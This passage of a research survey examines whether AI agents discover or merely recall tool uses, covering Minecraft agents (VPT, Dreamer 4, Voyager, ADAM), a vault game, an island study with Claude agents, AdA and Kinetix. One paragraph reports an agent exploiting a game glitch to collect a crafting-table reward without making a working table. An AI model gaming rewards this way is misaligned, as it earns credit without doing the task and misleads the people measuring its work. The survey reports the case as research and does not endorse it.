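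With task instructions, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes before it practised in the world model, while a similar agent without them made one in 0.1%. Practice then raised the first agent's rate to 29.0% and produced the first few diamonds, in 0.7% of 1,000 episodes. Reinforcement learning therefore improved an ability the agent already had from imitation, much as it did in VPT.

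All of Dreamer 4's pickaxe use was rewarded. The result is still notable because the VPT agents trained only by imitation made no pickaxes in the same test, despite having about 100 times as much data.

An agent trained this way would also struggle to find a new use for a tool. It practises inside a learned model, so it can discover only what the model predicts, and those predictions are based on what the recorded players did. If no player tried a particular trick, the model might wrongly predict whether it works. Similarly, Hafner and colleagues found that a model trained only on the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape, made poor predictions about the Nether, a region of lava and red rock. The final stage of training also penalised the agent for departing from the imitation policy, which would discourage unusual behaviour.

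### Uses that no reward paid for

VPT's imitation model learned a more interesting behaviour outside the tool sequence, called "pillar jumping", in which the player repeatedly jumps and places a block underneath to rise on a growing column. The model received no reward for this, and it counts as physical tool use under the permissive definition, much as moving a cube under a ledge would in XLand.

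The agent almost certainly didn't discover pillar jumping, which is a common technique among human players. The imitation model already did it before any reinforcement learning, when it had only watched people play and had not yet learned from its own attempts. A network can sometimes combine copied movements in a new way, but there is no reason to think this one did.

Another case is harder to trace to a reward. After reinforcement learning, VPT sometimes burned its old wooden pickaxes as furnace fuel once it had moved on to iron tools. The agent had made the pickaxes for digging, and it wasn't directly rewarded for burning them. Burning them did help it earn points for iron ingots, though. It rarely used coal as fuel, even though it was rewarded for collecting coal because coal is a good fuel.

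Baker and colleagues call this an advanced technique, which suggests that skilled players already knew it. The videos included people using furnaces, so the agent may have copied the trick from them and only shown it once it could reach the stage of using a furnace. It may also have found the trick by trial and error, since a player with a stone pickaxe has little other use for a wooden one. One could test this by putting the model from before reinforcement learning in front of a furnace with iron ore and an old pickaxe. If it burned the pickaxe, the habit came from the videos. If it didn't, it would still be worth searching the videos for examples, because the model might have learned the trick too weakly to show it.

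The agent probably also learned much of how it handles crafting tables from people. The quickest way to earn the points for cobblestone is to make a wooden pickaxe, leave the table behind and dig straight down, but then the agent has no table to make a stone pickaxe. Baker and colleagues call the reward deceptive for this reason. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) credits the imitation stage with helping the agent get past such traps, because human players tend to keep things they will need later.

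The same work describes an agent that exploited a glitch in the game to collect the reward for a crafting table without producing a working table. People are much less likely to have taught this behaviour, since a human player would gain nothing from it, so the agent probably found it by exploring. The exploit is a new use of the crafting controls, but it isn't physical tool use, and the agent was rewarded for it, though unintentionally.

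### Agents of 2026

Milestone rewards are still in use. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) trains agents to make an iron pickaxe from an empty inventory and rewards them for 12 kinds of event along the way, such as opening a crafting table (3 points) and making a stone pickaxe (20 points). The agent can earn each reward only a limited number of times, for a maximum of 140 points, 58 of which come from making the three pickaxes. Making tools is therefore directly rewarded, as it was for DreamerV3.

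Other recent agents start with human knowledge. In *WISE*, Cheng and Chen (2026) call reinforcement learning from scratch "prohibitively difficult" for tasks as long as finding diamonds. DreamerV3 did learn this task from scratch, but with the easier interface and a reward at every step of the tool sequence. Cheng and Chen's agent uses a model trained on images and text to work out what objects are good for, and carries out instructions with Steve-1, a controller built on VPT. It therefore inherits knowledge from text and human video. Inherited knowledge is also a difficulty with language-model agents such as Voyager.

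There is apparently still no clear case of an agent making and using a pickaxe in the full game without milestone rewards, human play or knowledge from text. The nearest result is in Craftax-Classic, a simpler survival game modelled on Minecraft. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that an agent with only an intrinsic reward unlocked more achievements there than several other curiosity-driven agents.

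## Do language-model agents discover tools or recall them?

In Minecraft, language-model agents mostly recall tools, because their models were trained on text about pickaxes and furnaces. On an unfamiliar island, however, agents with no assigned task found techniques that nobody had told them about, including one that the island's designers didn't know was possible. Whether an agent looks for such techniques seems to depend a lot on its instructions and on how freely it can experiment.

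In these agents, a program describes the situation in text, the language model replies with an action or some code, and the program carries it out. The model doesn't change during play, so anything the agent learns has to go into its notes, its saved programs or the running text of the session. The agents use no reinforcement learning and earn no reward as they play, so all their tool use is unrewarded in a narrow sense. The harder problem is to tell what they already knew.

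### Voyager proposes its own goals and writes code to reach them

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, describe a Minecraft agent controlled by GPT-4. (Guanzhi Wang led this work, and Rui Wang led POET.) The agent repeats four steps:

1. **Propose a goal.** GPT-4 receives the agent's inventory, surroundings, health, and past successes and failures. It has to suggest a next task that is new but not too hard, such as crafting a certain item.
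2. **Write code.** GPT-4 writes a short program that uses ready-made commands for jobs such as mining a block, crafting an item or killing a monster.
3. **Run and repair the code.** GPT-4 sees the game's messages and any errors, and a second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another goal.
4. **Save the code.** A successful program goes into a skill library, filed under a description of what it does. For each later task, the system retrieves the five most relevant programs so that GPT-4 can build on them.

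Voyager obtained 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. On average it made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds, a stone tool after 11 and an iron tool after 21. In one of three runs it also made a diamond tool, after 102 rounds. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that also used GPT-4, needed 92 rounds to make a wooden tool.

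When Wang and colleagues replaced the goals GPT-4 proposed with random ones, the number of items fell by 93%, which would leave four or five out of 63. A curriculum written by hand also did worse than GPT-4's. Removing the step in which GPT-4 checks its own success cut the number of items by 73%.

The 93% drop with random goals partly measures what GPT-4 had read. GPT-4 can suggest a stone pickaxe before an iron one because it already knows the order, whereas XLand's curriculum found tasks of the right difficulty by having the agent attempt them. The drop also doesn't measure how Voyager would do with no curriculum, because the agent can't yet reach many of the random goals.

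### Why Voyager's pickaxes can't show discovery

An agent that makes a pickaxe within a few rounds may have quickly worked out what a pickaxe is for, or it may have known before it started. Voyager's results fit both explanations, but there is a lot of evidence for the second.

Wang and colleagues openly credit Voyager's curriculum to GPT-4's "internet-scale knowledge", and they describe a Minecraft wiki as optional because even the weaker GPT-3.5 understood the game well. Their prompts also mention particular tools, including a sample question about how to make a wooden pickaxe. When a recipe fails, the game's messages list the missing materials.

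The mistakes also look like those of a player who has read about the game. GPT-4 proposed crafting a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game, and tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. It also wrote code for an "acacia axe", received an error, and changed the code to make a wooden axe from acacia planks. In that last case the agent learned from experience, but only to correct something it mostly knew.

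Another test shows that much of Voyager's skill came from GPT-4 itself. The team emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and set it four new tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its skill library and in 11 without it. The library mainly saved time, cutting the average number of rounds needed to make a diamond pickaxe from 36 to 19.

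Voyager also had little opportunity to find unusual uses for objects. Its prompt ruled out goals that involved placing or building things, because the agent couldn't see the screen to check the result. So it would not have set itself a task like building a step up to a ledge, which is closer to invention than following a recipe is.

### ADAM hides the names of actions and changes the recipes

In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) tried to make a Minecraft agent learn the game's rules for itself. They replaced the names of its actions with letters, so that the action for gathering wood might appear only as "a". In some tests they also changed the crafting recipes, which made the model's training data about Minecraft misleading.

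ADAM experiments to find out which items an action requires. It starts with every item it has encountered so far, performs the action several times, and records which items it lost and gained. A language model then guesses which items were necessary. To check the guess, ADAM removes one item at a time and tries the action again.

In Yu and Lu's example, the model treats a crafting table as necessary for all crafting, so it predicts that making planks requires a log and a table. When the agent tries without a log, it gets no planks, so ADAM records that planks depend on logs. The agent still gets planks without a table, so ADAM removes the table from the requirements.

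With the changed recipes, only ADAM obtained diamonds within the step limit. The other agents got no further than raw iron, which ADAM reached 4.6 times as fast as the best of them. With the ordinary recipes, another agent could also obtain diamonds, and ADAM was 2.2 times as fast. We would expect these results if the other agents had relied heavily on recall.

ADAM removes only part of the model's prior knowledge, though. The items keep their names, and the prompt describes the model as a Minecraft analysis assistant. More importantly, each letter stands for an action that the designers wrote in advance, and new actions such as mining become available once the agent has the right tool. So although ADAM can discover that an action needs a pickaxe, it can't find a use for the pickaxe beyond the actions the designers provided.

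The method could also miss some uses that are on the list. Suppose a furnace will burn either coal or an old wooden pickaxe, and the model predicts that smelting requires both. Smelting would still work with either one removed, because the other would serve as fuel, so ADAM would classify both as irrelevant. Testing pairs of items would fix this but would require many more experiments.

### A vault with an optional tool

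Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues wrote a text game, Lomekwi, instead of using Minecraft. In it, making a tool is helpful but optional. The agent is in a vault and has to open all *n* of its locked doors. It can examine an object, combine two objects it holds, or use an object on a door, and each takes one action. Picking things up doesn't count as an action.

Examining a door produces a key to a randomly chosen door, which may be a key the agent already has. It also produces a shard of one of *T* types. One pair of shard types combines to make a machine that produces the key to any door it is used on. An agent can therefore win by examining doors until it happens to have every key ("grinding") or by building the machine.

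To keep the model from guessing what things are for, the program gives the doors, keys, shards and machine new names in every episode. The team first tried pronounceable nonsense words. Claude Opus, Anthropic's largest model in the study, solved 24 of 40 episodes with them but sometimes invented a fantasy plot, including a "rune-sphere" that didn't exist. With random strings of letters and digits, it lost track of its possessions and solved none. The team chose single letters because the model solved 26 episodes with them and invented nothing.

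However, the commands kept their ordinary names. An agent that sees a command for combining two objects already has a strong hint that something can be made. It has to decide whether trying is worthwhile, but it doesn't have to come up with the idea of combining them.

#### Splitting success into parts

The team splits the chance of winning, *S*, into four quantities:

- ***C*, curiosity:** the chance that the agent at some point holds both of the right shards.
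- ***R*, recognition:** the chance that it builds the machine, given that it has held them.
- ***E*, efficiency:** the chance that it wins, given that it has built the machine.
- ***G*, grinding:** the chance that it wins without building the machine.

An agent has to hold the shards before it can build, so the chance of building is *CR* and the chance of building and then winning is *CRE*. Adding the wins without the machine gives

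$$S = CRE + G.$$

This is true of any agent, because every win either involves the machine or doesn't, and it is useful because a rise in *G* can hide a fall in *R*.

These quantities measure less than their names suggest. An agent can have high "curiosity" just by picking up everything that falls out of the doors while grinding. It can also show "recognition" by luck, because when there are only two types of shard, combining one of each always makes the machine.

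#### The budget for ten doors

The agent has a limited number of actions:

$$B = \lfloor 1.2\,(nH_n + n) \rfloor, \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac1n.$$

The term *nH<sub>n</sub>* is the average number of examinations needed to collect all *n* keys when each one is random. The agent then needs *n* more actions to use the keys, and the factor of 1.2 allows some room for bad luck. For ten doors, *H*<sub>10</sub> is about 2.929, so

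$$B = \lfloor 1.2\,(29.29 + 10) \rfloor = \lfloor 47.15 \rfloor = 47.$$

An agent that grinds has to save ten actions for opening the doors, which leaves 37 examinations. It finds all ten keys in about 80.9% of episodes.

Building the machine is safer, though a model that never builds it will still usually win. With four types of shard, there are six pairs to try. If the agent tries all six and then spends 20 actions getting keys from the machine and using them, it still has 21 examinations in which to find the shards, which is enough about 99% of the time.

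### Larger models built the machine less often

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues tested three Claude models and seven from Qwen, a family with published weights. Each model played 180 episodes, 20 for each combination of 9, 10 or 11 doors with 2, 3 or 4 types of shard.

Larger models generally won more often, but they didn't always build the machine more often. Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, and the Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) built it less often than the one with 4 billion. Recognition dropped in these larger models, while curiosity and efficiency generally rose with size, apart from a dip in efficiency for the middle Qwen3.5 model.

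The evidence for this trend comes from only three models in each of two families. The team left four other models out of its graphs because those models built the machine too rarely for the team to measure their efficiency well. One of the four was the smallest Qwen3.5 model, so in that family the building rate apparently rises and then falls as model size increases.

A second experiment tested recognition alone, using software tool calls instead of shards and machines. Each model had to solve a long-division problem and had 4 to 20 programs it could call, all with uninformative names, one of which would give the answer. The table shows how often each Qwen3.5 model found that program, first without a hint and then after being told that exactly one program could solve the problem.

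| Parameters | Found it without a hint | Software tool calls per episode, no hint | Found it with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 29% | 3.1 | 42% |
| 4 billion | 10% | 1.0 | 28% |
| 9 billion | 5% | 0.5 | 24% |
| 27 billion | 2% | 0.2 | 60% |

Without the hint, the largest model solved 157 of 180 problems by hand, and its overall success rate was 88%, compared with 46% for the smallest. The largest model had little reason to try unexplained programs, so its low recognition score doesn't look like much of a failure.

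An older model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, is a better example of a costly one. It found the useful program only 6% of the time and solved none of the problems by hand. With the hint, it found the program 85% of the time. Both models could search perfectly well, but they mostly didn't unless they had been told that searching would pay. (The older families' results were also less regular. Qwen3's recognition peaked at 93% for the 8-billion model before collapsing.)

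Several features of the tests may have discouraged the agents from experimenting. In the vault game, the prompt told the agent to "think briefly" and use as few actions as possible, and each reply was limited to 1,500 tokens, roughly 1,100 words. The team also switched off the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models' "thinking", in which a model reasons at length before it answers. Larger models may be better at following the instruction to save actions, which could explain some of the fall in recognition.

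### Thirteen agents on an island with no task

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) removed the task. They connected Claude Opus 4.7, working through an ordinary coding assistant, to a body on a simulated island. The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Its tallest point was a column called the Spire. The agent, named Eko, received text descriptions of its surroundings and had six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw.

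Thirteen copies of Eko each spent thirty hours alone on identical islands. Every hour, the program reset the island and cleared the session, but each agent kept the files where it recorded events and techniques. The prompt included a file describing Eko as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted.

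Twelve of the thirteen agents recorded that they could reach higher platforms by jumping and then moving in mid-air. The other agent wrote that jumping was useless for climbing and marked that claim as verified. It never stood on a raised platform and spent much of its time arranging cubes into pictures.

Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, which is too tall to jump onto from the platform below. Three first stacked blocks into a column, and five used the rock as a step. This is physical tool use on the permissive definition, and a much clearer case than XLand's pyramid episode. One agent carried the rock up, placed it, climbed on and jumped, but fell short. It then fetched blocks, stacked them on the rock and tried again.

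The model's training text must have included many descriptions of people standing on things to reach higher places, so the general idea almost certainly wasn't new to the model. The agents still had to discover how to make it work on this island, including where the rock would go and how high they could jump.

#### A technique the designers didn't know about

A block thrown straight up at full speed from the ground doesn't get high enough to land on the Spire. Six agents discovered that they could throw it much higher in the middle of a jump, because the block keeps some of the thrower's velocity. (Seven recorded the technique, but only six also explained and tested it.)

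One of them worked this out in its sixth hour. It had measured a peak height of 19.55 for a throw from the ground. A throw during a jump reached 32.24, about six units more than the agent expected. It suggested that the block was inheriting its upward velocity, and predicted that a throw on the way down would peak lower than one from the ground. That throw reached 16.27.

The island's code gives a thrown object the velocity

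$$\vec v = s\,\hat d + 6\hat y + 0.35\,\vec v_{\text{body}}$$

where *s* is the chosen speed, up to 10, *d̂* is the chosen direction and *ŷ* points upwards. The last term is the inherited velocity. Cloos and colleagues hadn't asked for it. OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, running GPT-5.5, added it when it wrote the code for the island.

So nobody planted this technique for the agents to find, but a language model did write the rule into the code, perhaps because the rule is familiar from physics and other games. Opus 4.7 could have learned it from the same sources. The agent probably recalled the principle and discovered that it applied on the island. Its test on the way down is good evidence of the discovery, because the test could have shown the explanation to be wrong.

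Only three of the thirteen Opus agents had found the technique by the end of hour ten. None of the thirteen runs with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the thirteen with Haiku 4.5 found it, but those runs lasted only ten hours. That isn't strong evidence of a difference between models. If three discoveries were distributed at random among 26 runs, thirteen with Opus and thirteen with one of the other models, all three would be in Opus runs about 11% of the time.

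### Did the agents learn anything they could use?

Cloos and colleagues gave the thirteen experienced agents four tasks they hadn't been preparing for, with an hour for each. They compared these agents with thirteen new ones that used the same model and prompt but had blank memory files.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
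| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing any platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | About the same | About the same |

The first task rewards a discovery that the designers had hidden. Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers, but a hard enough impact from the rock produces more. Almost all the agents had discovered this during their thirty hours.

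To check that the notes were responsible, the team erased every mention of a chosen technique from an agent's files and tested it again, with five runs per task for each version. Without its notes on the rock, one agent went from six towers to two, while its other scores stayed the same. Another agent, without its notes on throwing during a jump, took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. However, it got more objects there, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

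These removals are the best evidence here that the agents discovered something. If the model had already known that the rock makes cubes, erasing the notes should have made no difference. But the team chose which three agents to edit, and repeated runs of one agent don't show how the others would respond.

The third agent had written a false note saying that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. After the note was erased, it built taller towers. False notes may also explain why two experienced agents built towers of only four blocks in the last task, a worse result than any new agent's.

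#### Removing the curious personality

To test whether describing Eko as curious had produced all this exploring, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents with Opus 4.7, without that description or most of the other instructions. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

The reduced version still contained some encouragement. The agents received an automatic message to continue with whatever they wanted to do. Their blank memory files came with advice to record hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them, which is close to asking for experiments.

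The model or the coding assistant seems to have mattered more than the personality. Five agents using GPT-5.5 through Codex and five using Kimi K2.6 through Kimi Code had the same description of a curious personality but did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire.

### Why do the two studies give such different pictures?

Larger models in the vault were less likely to make a tool that would have helped them, but the most capable Claude model on the island explored widely and found several techniques. These results are compatible because the studies define discovery differently and put the agents in very different conditions.

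| | Vault game | Island |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of discovery | The agent builds the machine | The agent records a technique and, in some cases, tests it or does better later |
| Goal | Open every door in as few actions as possible | None assigned |
| Time | 47 actions when there are ten doors | 30 hours |
| Cost of a failed experiment | At least one action | Usually little, because the island resets every hour |
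| Memory | One episode | Files that last for the whole run |
| Names of objects | Single letters | Ordinary words, such as "Rock" |

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues credit an agent with a discovery if it made a machine by trying combinations at random, but not if it suspected a machine was possible and decided to grind instead. Cloos and colleagues have a stricter standard for throwing during a jump, because the agent had to explain the effect and test it. But they gave each agent thirty hours to find any of many possible techniques, while the vault contains only one.

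The studies' use of different models can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku 4.5 took part in both. In the vault, Haiku built more often than Opus 4.8. On the island, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku on each of four signs of play, such as inventing rules, over the first ten hours. Another language model assigned those scores, and they don't measure tool discovery directly, but they suggest that the larger model isn't generally less inclined to explore.

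Instructions probably explain part of the difference. One sentence about a useful program raised the largest Qwen3.5 model's recognition from 2% to 60%. Removing Eko's curious personality had no such effect, but a personality description is a much weaker hint than a statement that a search will succeed. The vault's instruction to save actions may matter more than anything in Eko's prompt, because it gives the agent a reason not to experiment.

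The tower task suggests that time matters too. Nearly all the agents learned to make cubes from the rock in thirty hours, but only two of the thirteen new agents built more than two towers in their single hour. One new agent finished two towers and said this was the maximum. The automatic message kept it going, and it went to look at the rock, put it down and noticed an extra cube nearby. It then threw the rock hard, got more cubes and went on to build five towers. In the vault, an agent that settles for the obvious method is unlikely to get a second chance to find a better one.

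Memory certainly explains some of the later success, since erasing notes removed that success. It may also help agents make discoveries. The agent that worked out the mid-jump throw compared its results with a measurement it had made two hours and two resets earlier. But memory can also stop an agent from looking, as it did for the one that dismissed jumping.

No experiment has yet varied these conditions separately. The simplest first test would run the vault game with the same models and a much larger budget, with and without the instruction to save actions. If Opus then built the machine as often as Haiku, its low recognition score would mostly reflect the game's rules. A third version could keep the letters and the recipe unchanged but let the agents carry notes from one episode to the next, so that the time spent finding the machine would also help them in later episodes.

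## Does more varied training widen the uses an agent finds for its actions?

More varied training usually raises an agent's score on unfamiliar tasks, as long as useless training tasks are filtered out. It is much less clear that variety widens the set of uses the agent finds for its actions, because most experiments on variety measure scores and don't count uses. Their findings about particular uses are mixed. An agent that practised on tasks from a pool of 25 billion in XLand still couldn't use one object to push two others together. But an agent trained on random physics puzzles sometimes drove a car away from its goal to get a run-up, in a puzzle that agents trained directly on it never solved.

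### A claim that an experiment could refute

A direct test, proposed earlier, is to give otherwise similar agents equal amounts of training on either a narrower or a wider range of tasks, then count the uses they find for their actions on a set of test tasks. The wider training set should contain all of the narrower one, and the test tasks should appear in neither. If varied training widens the range of uses, agents trained on the wider set should find more.

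The wider set of training environments has to contain the narrow one. Otherwise, an agent trained on the wider set might do better only because its environments were easier or more like the probes. Giving both agents the same total practice makes the test harder to pass, since the agent trained on the wider set gets less practice in each environment. XLand's ablations don't meet these conditions because they changed how training picked its tasks, and hide-and-seek's randomisation experiments don't because they changed the number of walls as well as their variety.

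Researchers would also need a rule for counting uses. They could write several probes for each use, such as pushing one object with another, blocking a line of sight or climbing on something. An agent would get credit for a use if it succeeded in at least, say, a fifth of its attempts and succeeded less often once the researchers disabled that use, for example by fixing the loose object to the floor. Without that control, an agent could get credit for a use it never showed. XLand's agent may have earned its reward on the gap task that way, by pulling the target towards it.

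An agent's average score doesn't reliably show how many uses it has found. Suppose there are ten uses, with one probe for each. An agent that has learned three of them and succeeds at each 90% of the time averages 27%. An agent that has learned eight but succeeds at each only 30% of the time averages 24%, a lower score despite more than twice as many uses. The score can also rise without any new use, as in XLand, where an agent earns more by doing the same thing faster.

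Training can vary in its layouts, its goals or its kinds of physical interaction. More layouts put walls and objects in new places, which mostly gives an agent new occasions for uses it already has, though a layout occasionally makes a new use worthwhile. More goals change what is worth doing. An agent that never has to block the line of sight between two objects has little reason to use a third as a screen. More kinds of physical interaction change what the actions can do. If lifting an object destroys it, for example, pushing becomes valuable.

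The last kind of variation seems the most likely to widen an agent's uses for its actions, because it can make new uses possible. An agent can't learn to push boxes that won't slide, however many layouts it trains on. But many simulators already allow far more uses than their agents find, and in those simulators new layouts and goals could be enough.

### What a larger sample of environments can and can't add

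A simple model shows why variety might help. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all possible environments need a particular use, and that training draws *n* environments at random. The probability that at least one of them needs the use is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 0.1% of environments require a particular use of an action, a random sample of 100 environments has a 9.5% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 5,000 has a 99.3% chance.

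On average, the same share of training episodes requires the use, whichever sample the agent trains on. If training lasts a million episodes, spread evenly over the environments, that share is about 1,000 episodes. With 100 environments, the agent usually gets no such episodes, but about one time in ten it gets 10,000 or more. With 5,000 environments, it almost always gets some, typically 200 in each of about five environments.

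This can make variety harmful when practice is short. Suppose that learning a use takes 2,000 relevant episodes, and that there are 50 such uses, each needed in a different 0.1% of environments. An agent in the narrow set needs only one environment that requires a given use, while an agent in the wide set needs at least ten that require the same use, which happens only about 3% of the time.

| Total practice | Uses learned on average, 100 environments | Uses learned on average, 5,000 environments |
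|---|---|---|
| 1 million episodes | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 million episodes | 4.8 | 49.7 |

More practice doesn't help the narrow agent, because its environments don't require the other uses. The figure of 2,000 episodes is invented, and real skills overlap, so practising one use can speed up learning another. But the model suggests that variety could appear useless or even harmful in an experiment with a small training budget, yet helpful in the same experiment with a larger one.

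An automatic curriculum can make a rare use of an action more common in training by repeating the tasks that require it. As with XLand's filter, this tends to work only once the agent occasionally succeeds at those tasks.

If no environment requires the use, *p* is zero and so is the probability, however large the sample. The agent might still discover the use as a shortcut in an environment that permits it. Otherwise it can only find it by generalising, which means combining things it learned for other purposes. Variety may help here too, since an agent can memorise what to do in 100 worlds but probably not in 50,000.

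### AdA: a larger pool of tasks, but no spacer tool

AdA, DeepMind's successor to the XLand agents, comes closest to testing variety at very large scale. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes how AdA's worlds add rules of the form "when a yellow sphere is near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears". When a game hides these rules, AdA has to experiment to find them. It gets several trials at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and remembers the earlier ones, although its network's weights don't change.

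The team trained agents on two pools of tasks for the same number of steps. The small pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games to make 200 million tasks, and the large one combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make 25 billion. With networks of the same size, agents trained on the large pool scored higher. The difference was especially clear at the 20th percentile of tasks, where agents do badly, and it was bigger for the larger of two networks. The team suggests that large networks are prone to overfitting a small pool.

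That is good evidence that a larger pool improves performance on new tasks of the same general kind. It doesn't show which kind of variety helped, because the number of worlds and the number of games increased together, and each game includes both a goal and its rules. The team also didn't compare what agents trained on each pool did with objects.

Task counts like these can overstate how many tasks the agent practised on. AdA's main single-player run lasted 100 billion steps, and each trial takes at least 75 steps, so the agent can't have practised on more than about 5% of a pool of 25 billion tasks. The number of worlds is more informative when a use depends on the layout. If 0.1% of worlds need a particular use, the sampling model gives a 98% chance that a pool of 4,000 worlds includes at least one of them. Increasing the pool to 50,000 worlds matters mainly for much rarer uses. If only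 one world in 20,000 needs the use, the chance rises from 18% to 92%.

A second comparison varied the layouts and kept the goals, objects and rules the same. One pool had 4,000 worlds. The other had a single empty room, with thousands of starting positions for the objects to give a comparable number of tasks. In the empty room, performance began to fall when the network's main component grew beyond 42 million parameters. With many layouts, performance kept improving up to at least 75 million, which shows that varied layouts make larger networks useful. But the team tested each group of agents only on tasks from its own pool, so the comparison doesn't show that varied layouts teach an agent to do more things.

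#### Three ways to bring objects together

The most relevant result is in AdA's hand-written probe tasks. Three of them block the obvious way of moving objects, which is to pick them up:

- In "Push, don't lift", any object vanishes if the player lifts it. The player has to push cubes with its body.
- In "Spacer tool", the player has to bring two objects together, but they vanish if it lifts or touches them. It has to push them with another object.
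- In "Transform to transport", lifting and touching are again ruled out. The player has to use the rules to turn one object into something it can carry, move it, and turn it back.

Spacer tool is a very clear test of physical tool use. The player moves one object in order to move another, which would count as tool use even for biologists who exclude standing on a box. The player is rewarded only for the outcome, which requires the tool.

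AdA couldn't solve the task that required using one object to move another, although people could. The team notes that such tasks are extremely rare in XLand and that the vast majority require lifting. A bigger pool from the same generator would therefore mostly have given AdA more practice at lifting. This fits the sampling model well, because the 25 billion tasks probably included some that required moving one object with another, but they would have been a tiny share of what AdA practised on. The result also doesn't rule out that pushing one object with another is hard to control.

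Showing AdA what to do may not be enough either. In early tests, the team let it watch a person play the first trial of some probe tasks. This worked remarkably well on some tasks, but the team concluded that demonstrations can't overcome the limits of AdA's training tasks.

The paper's conclusion lists tool use among the kinds of adaptation that AdA shows. That seems too generous given the failure on Spacer tool, unless "tool use" means something looser, such as combining objects according to the rules. The obvious next experiment would be to compare the agents from the small and large pools on these three probes. All three require much the same result by different means, so the number an agent solves would be a small count of the uses it finds.

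### Kinetix: one goal and very different machines

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) takes almost the opposite approach, keeping the goal fixed and varying the machinery. In every level of its two-dimensional world, the agent must make the green shape touch the blue one without touching anything red. A random generator builds each level from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and the agent controls every motor and thruster in it. The same motor command might turn a car's wheel in one level and swing an arm in another, so the agent has to work out what its commands do each time.

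That makes Kinetix well suited to studying how agents use their actions, though tools can be hard to tell apart from the agent's body. A motorised arm that the agent swings is arguably part of its body. But when the agent uses that arm to knock a loose ball into the green shape, pushing the shape towards the blue one, it is using the ball as a tool.

The reward is 1 for success and −1 for touching red, plus a small amount for bringing green and blue closer together. Matthews and colleagues trained agents for 5 billion steps on random levels of one of three sizes, then tested them on 74 human-designed levels. Without practice on the test levels, the agents solved most of the small ones and some of the medium ones. On the large levels they improved only slowly and unevenly.

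#### Random variety can be worse than useless

At every level size, agents did better when a filter chose their training levels than when they trained on random ones. Agents trained on large, unfiltered levels did worse on the test levels than a policy that picks its actions at random. Matthews and colleagues think that more random levels are impossible as complexity increases, which leaves the agent less to learn from.

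Their filter regularly tries the agent on 12,288 random levels and keeps the 1,024 with the highest "learnability",

$$p(1-p),$$

where *p* here is the agent's success rate on the level. Impossible levels score 0, as do levels that the agent always solves. A level that it solves half the time scores 0.25, the maximum.

The filter keeps one level in twelve, so it can make a rare kind of level at most twelve times as common among the levels it selects. Like XLand's filter, it does little to promote levels that the agent almost never solves, because one success in a thousand attempts gives a score of about 0.001, which is 1/250 of the maximum. Two other published methods for choosing levels did no better than random sampling, so not every curriculum helps.

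#### Driving away from the goal

In a test level called Car-Ramp, a car has to jump a gap to reach its target. It first has to move away from the target to get up enough speed, which loses reward in the short run. Agents trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. A general agent trained on random large levels, which had never seen this one, solved it about 5% of the time. After a little training on the level, the general agent solved it reliably.

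Driving away from a target in order to reach it is a new use for the motor command, at least compared with driving straight there. It isn't physical tool use, because the agent moves only the car. Success in 5% of attempts is plenty for reinforcement learning to work with, because Matthews and colleagues normally run 2,048 copies of a level at once and so get about 100 successes each time every copy has had an attempt.

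This is probably the best single piece of evidence that varied training can lead an agent to a use that direct training misses. But the result comes from only one general agent, which had trained for 5 billion steps, five times as long as the agents that started from scratch. Matthews and colleagues also stress that the result is an exception, since general training succeeded and direct training failed on only 2 of the 74 levels.

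We also can't tell how the general agent learned to take a run-up. The generator can produce the hand-made levels, so some random training levels may well have rewarded a run-up. Variety would then have helped by including levels that taught the skill. If no training level rewarded it, the agent generalised from other kinds of movement. Searching the training levels for similar gaps would help settle this.

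Another of their tests looked directly at behaviour by putting the target out of reach at the top of the screen, so that the best the agent could do was move its machine underneath. A general agent trained on medium levels did this very well with a car and a thruster-driven machine, a bit less well with a snake, and noticeably less well with 2,000 random three-part bodies, although still better than chance. So it had learned to move bodies it hadn't seen before, which is one use of its actions carried out in many ways.

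An agent can also lose uses for its actions when its training narrows. In a single run, an agent trained first on small levels, then on medium ones, then on small ones again. Its performance on medium test levels rose in the second stage and fell in the third.

### Diverse starting states in robot manipulation

An environment can also vary in where each episode begins. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper on six tasks, such as screwing a leg into a table and sliding a drawer into a cabinet. The layout and goal of a task stayed much the same, but the robot could start in four kinds of situation: with its gripper away from the object, close to it, holding it in the air, or touching it when the object was nearly in place.

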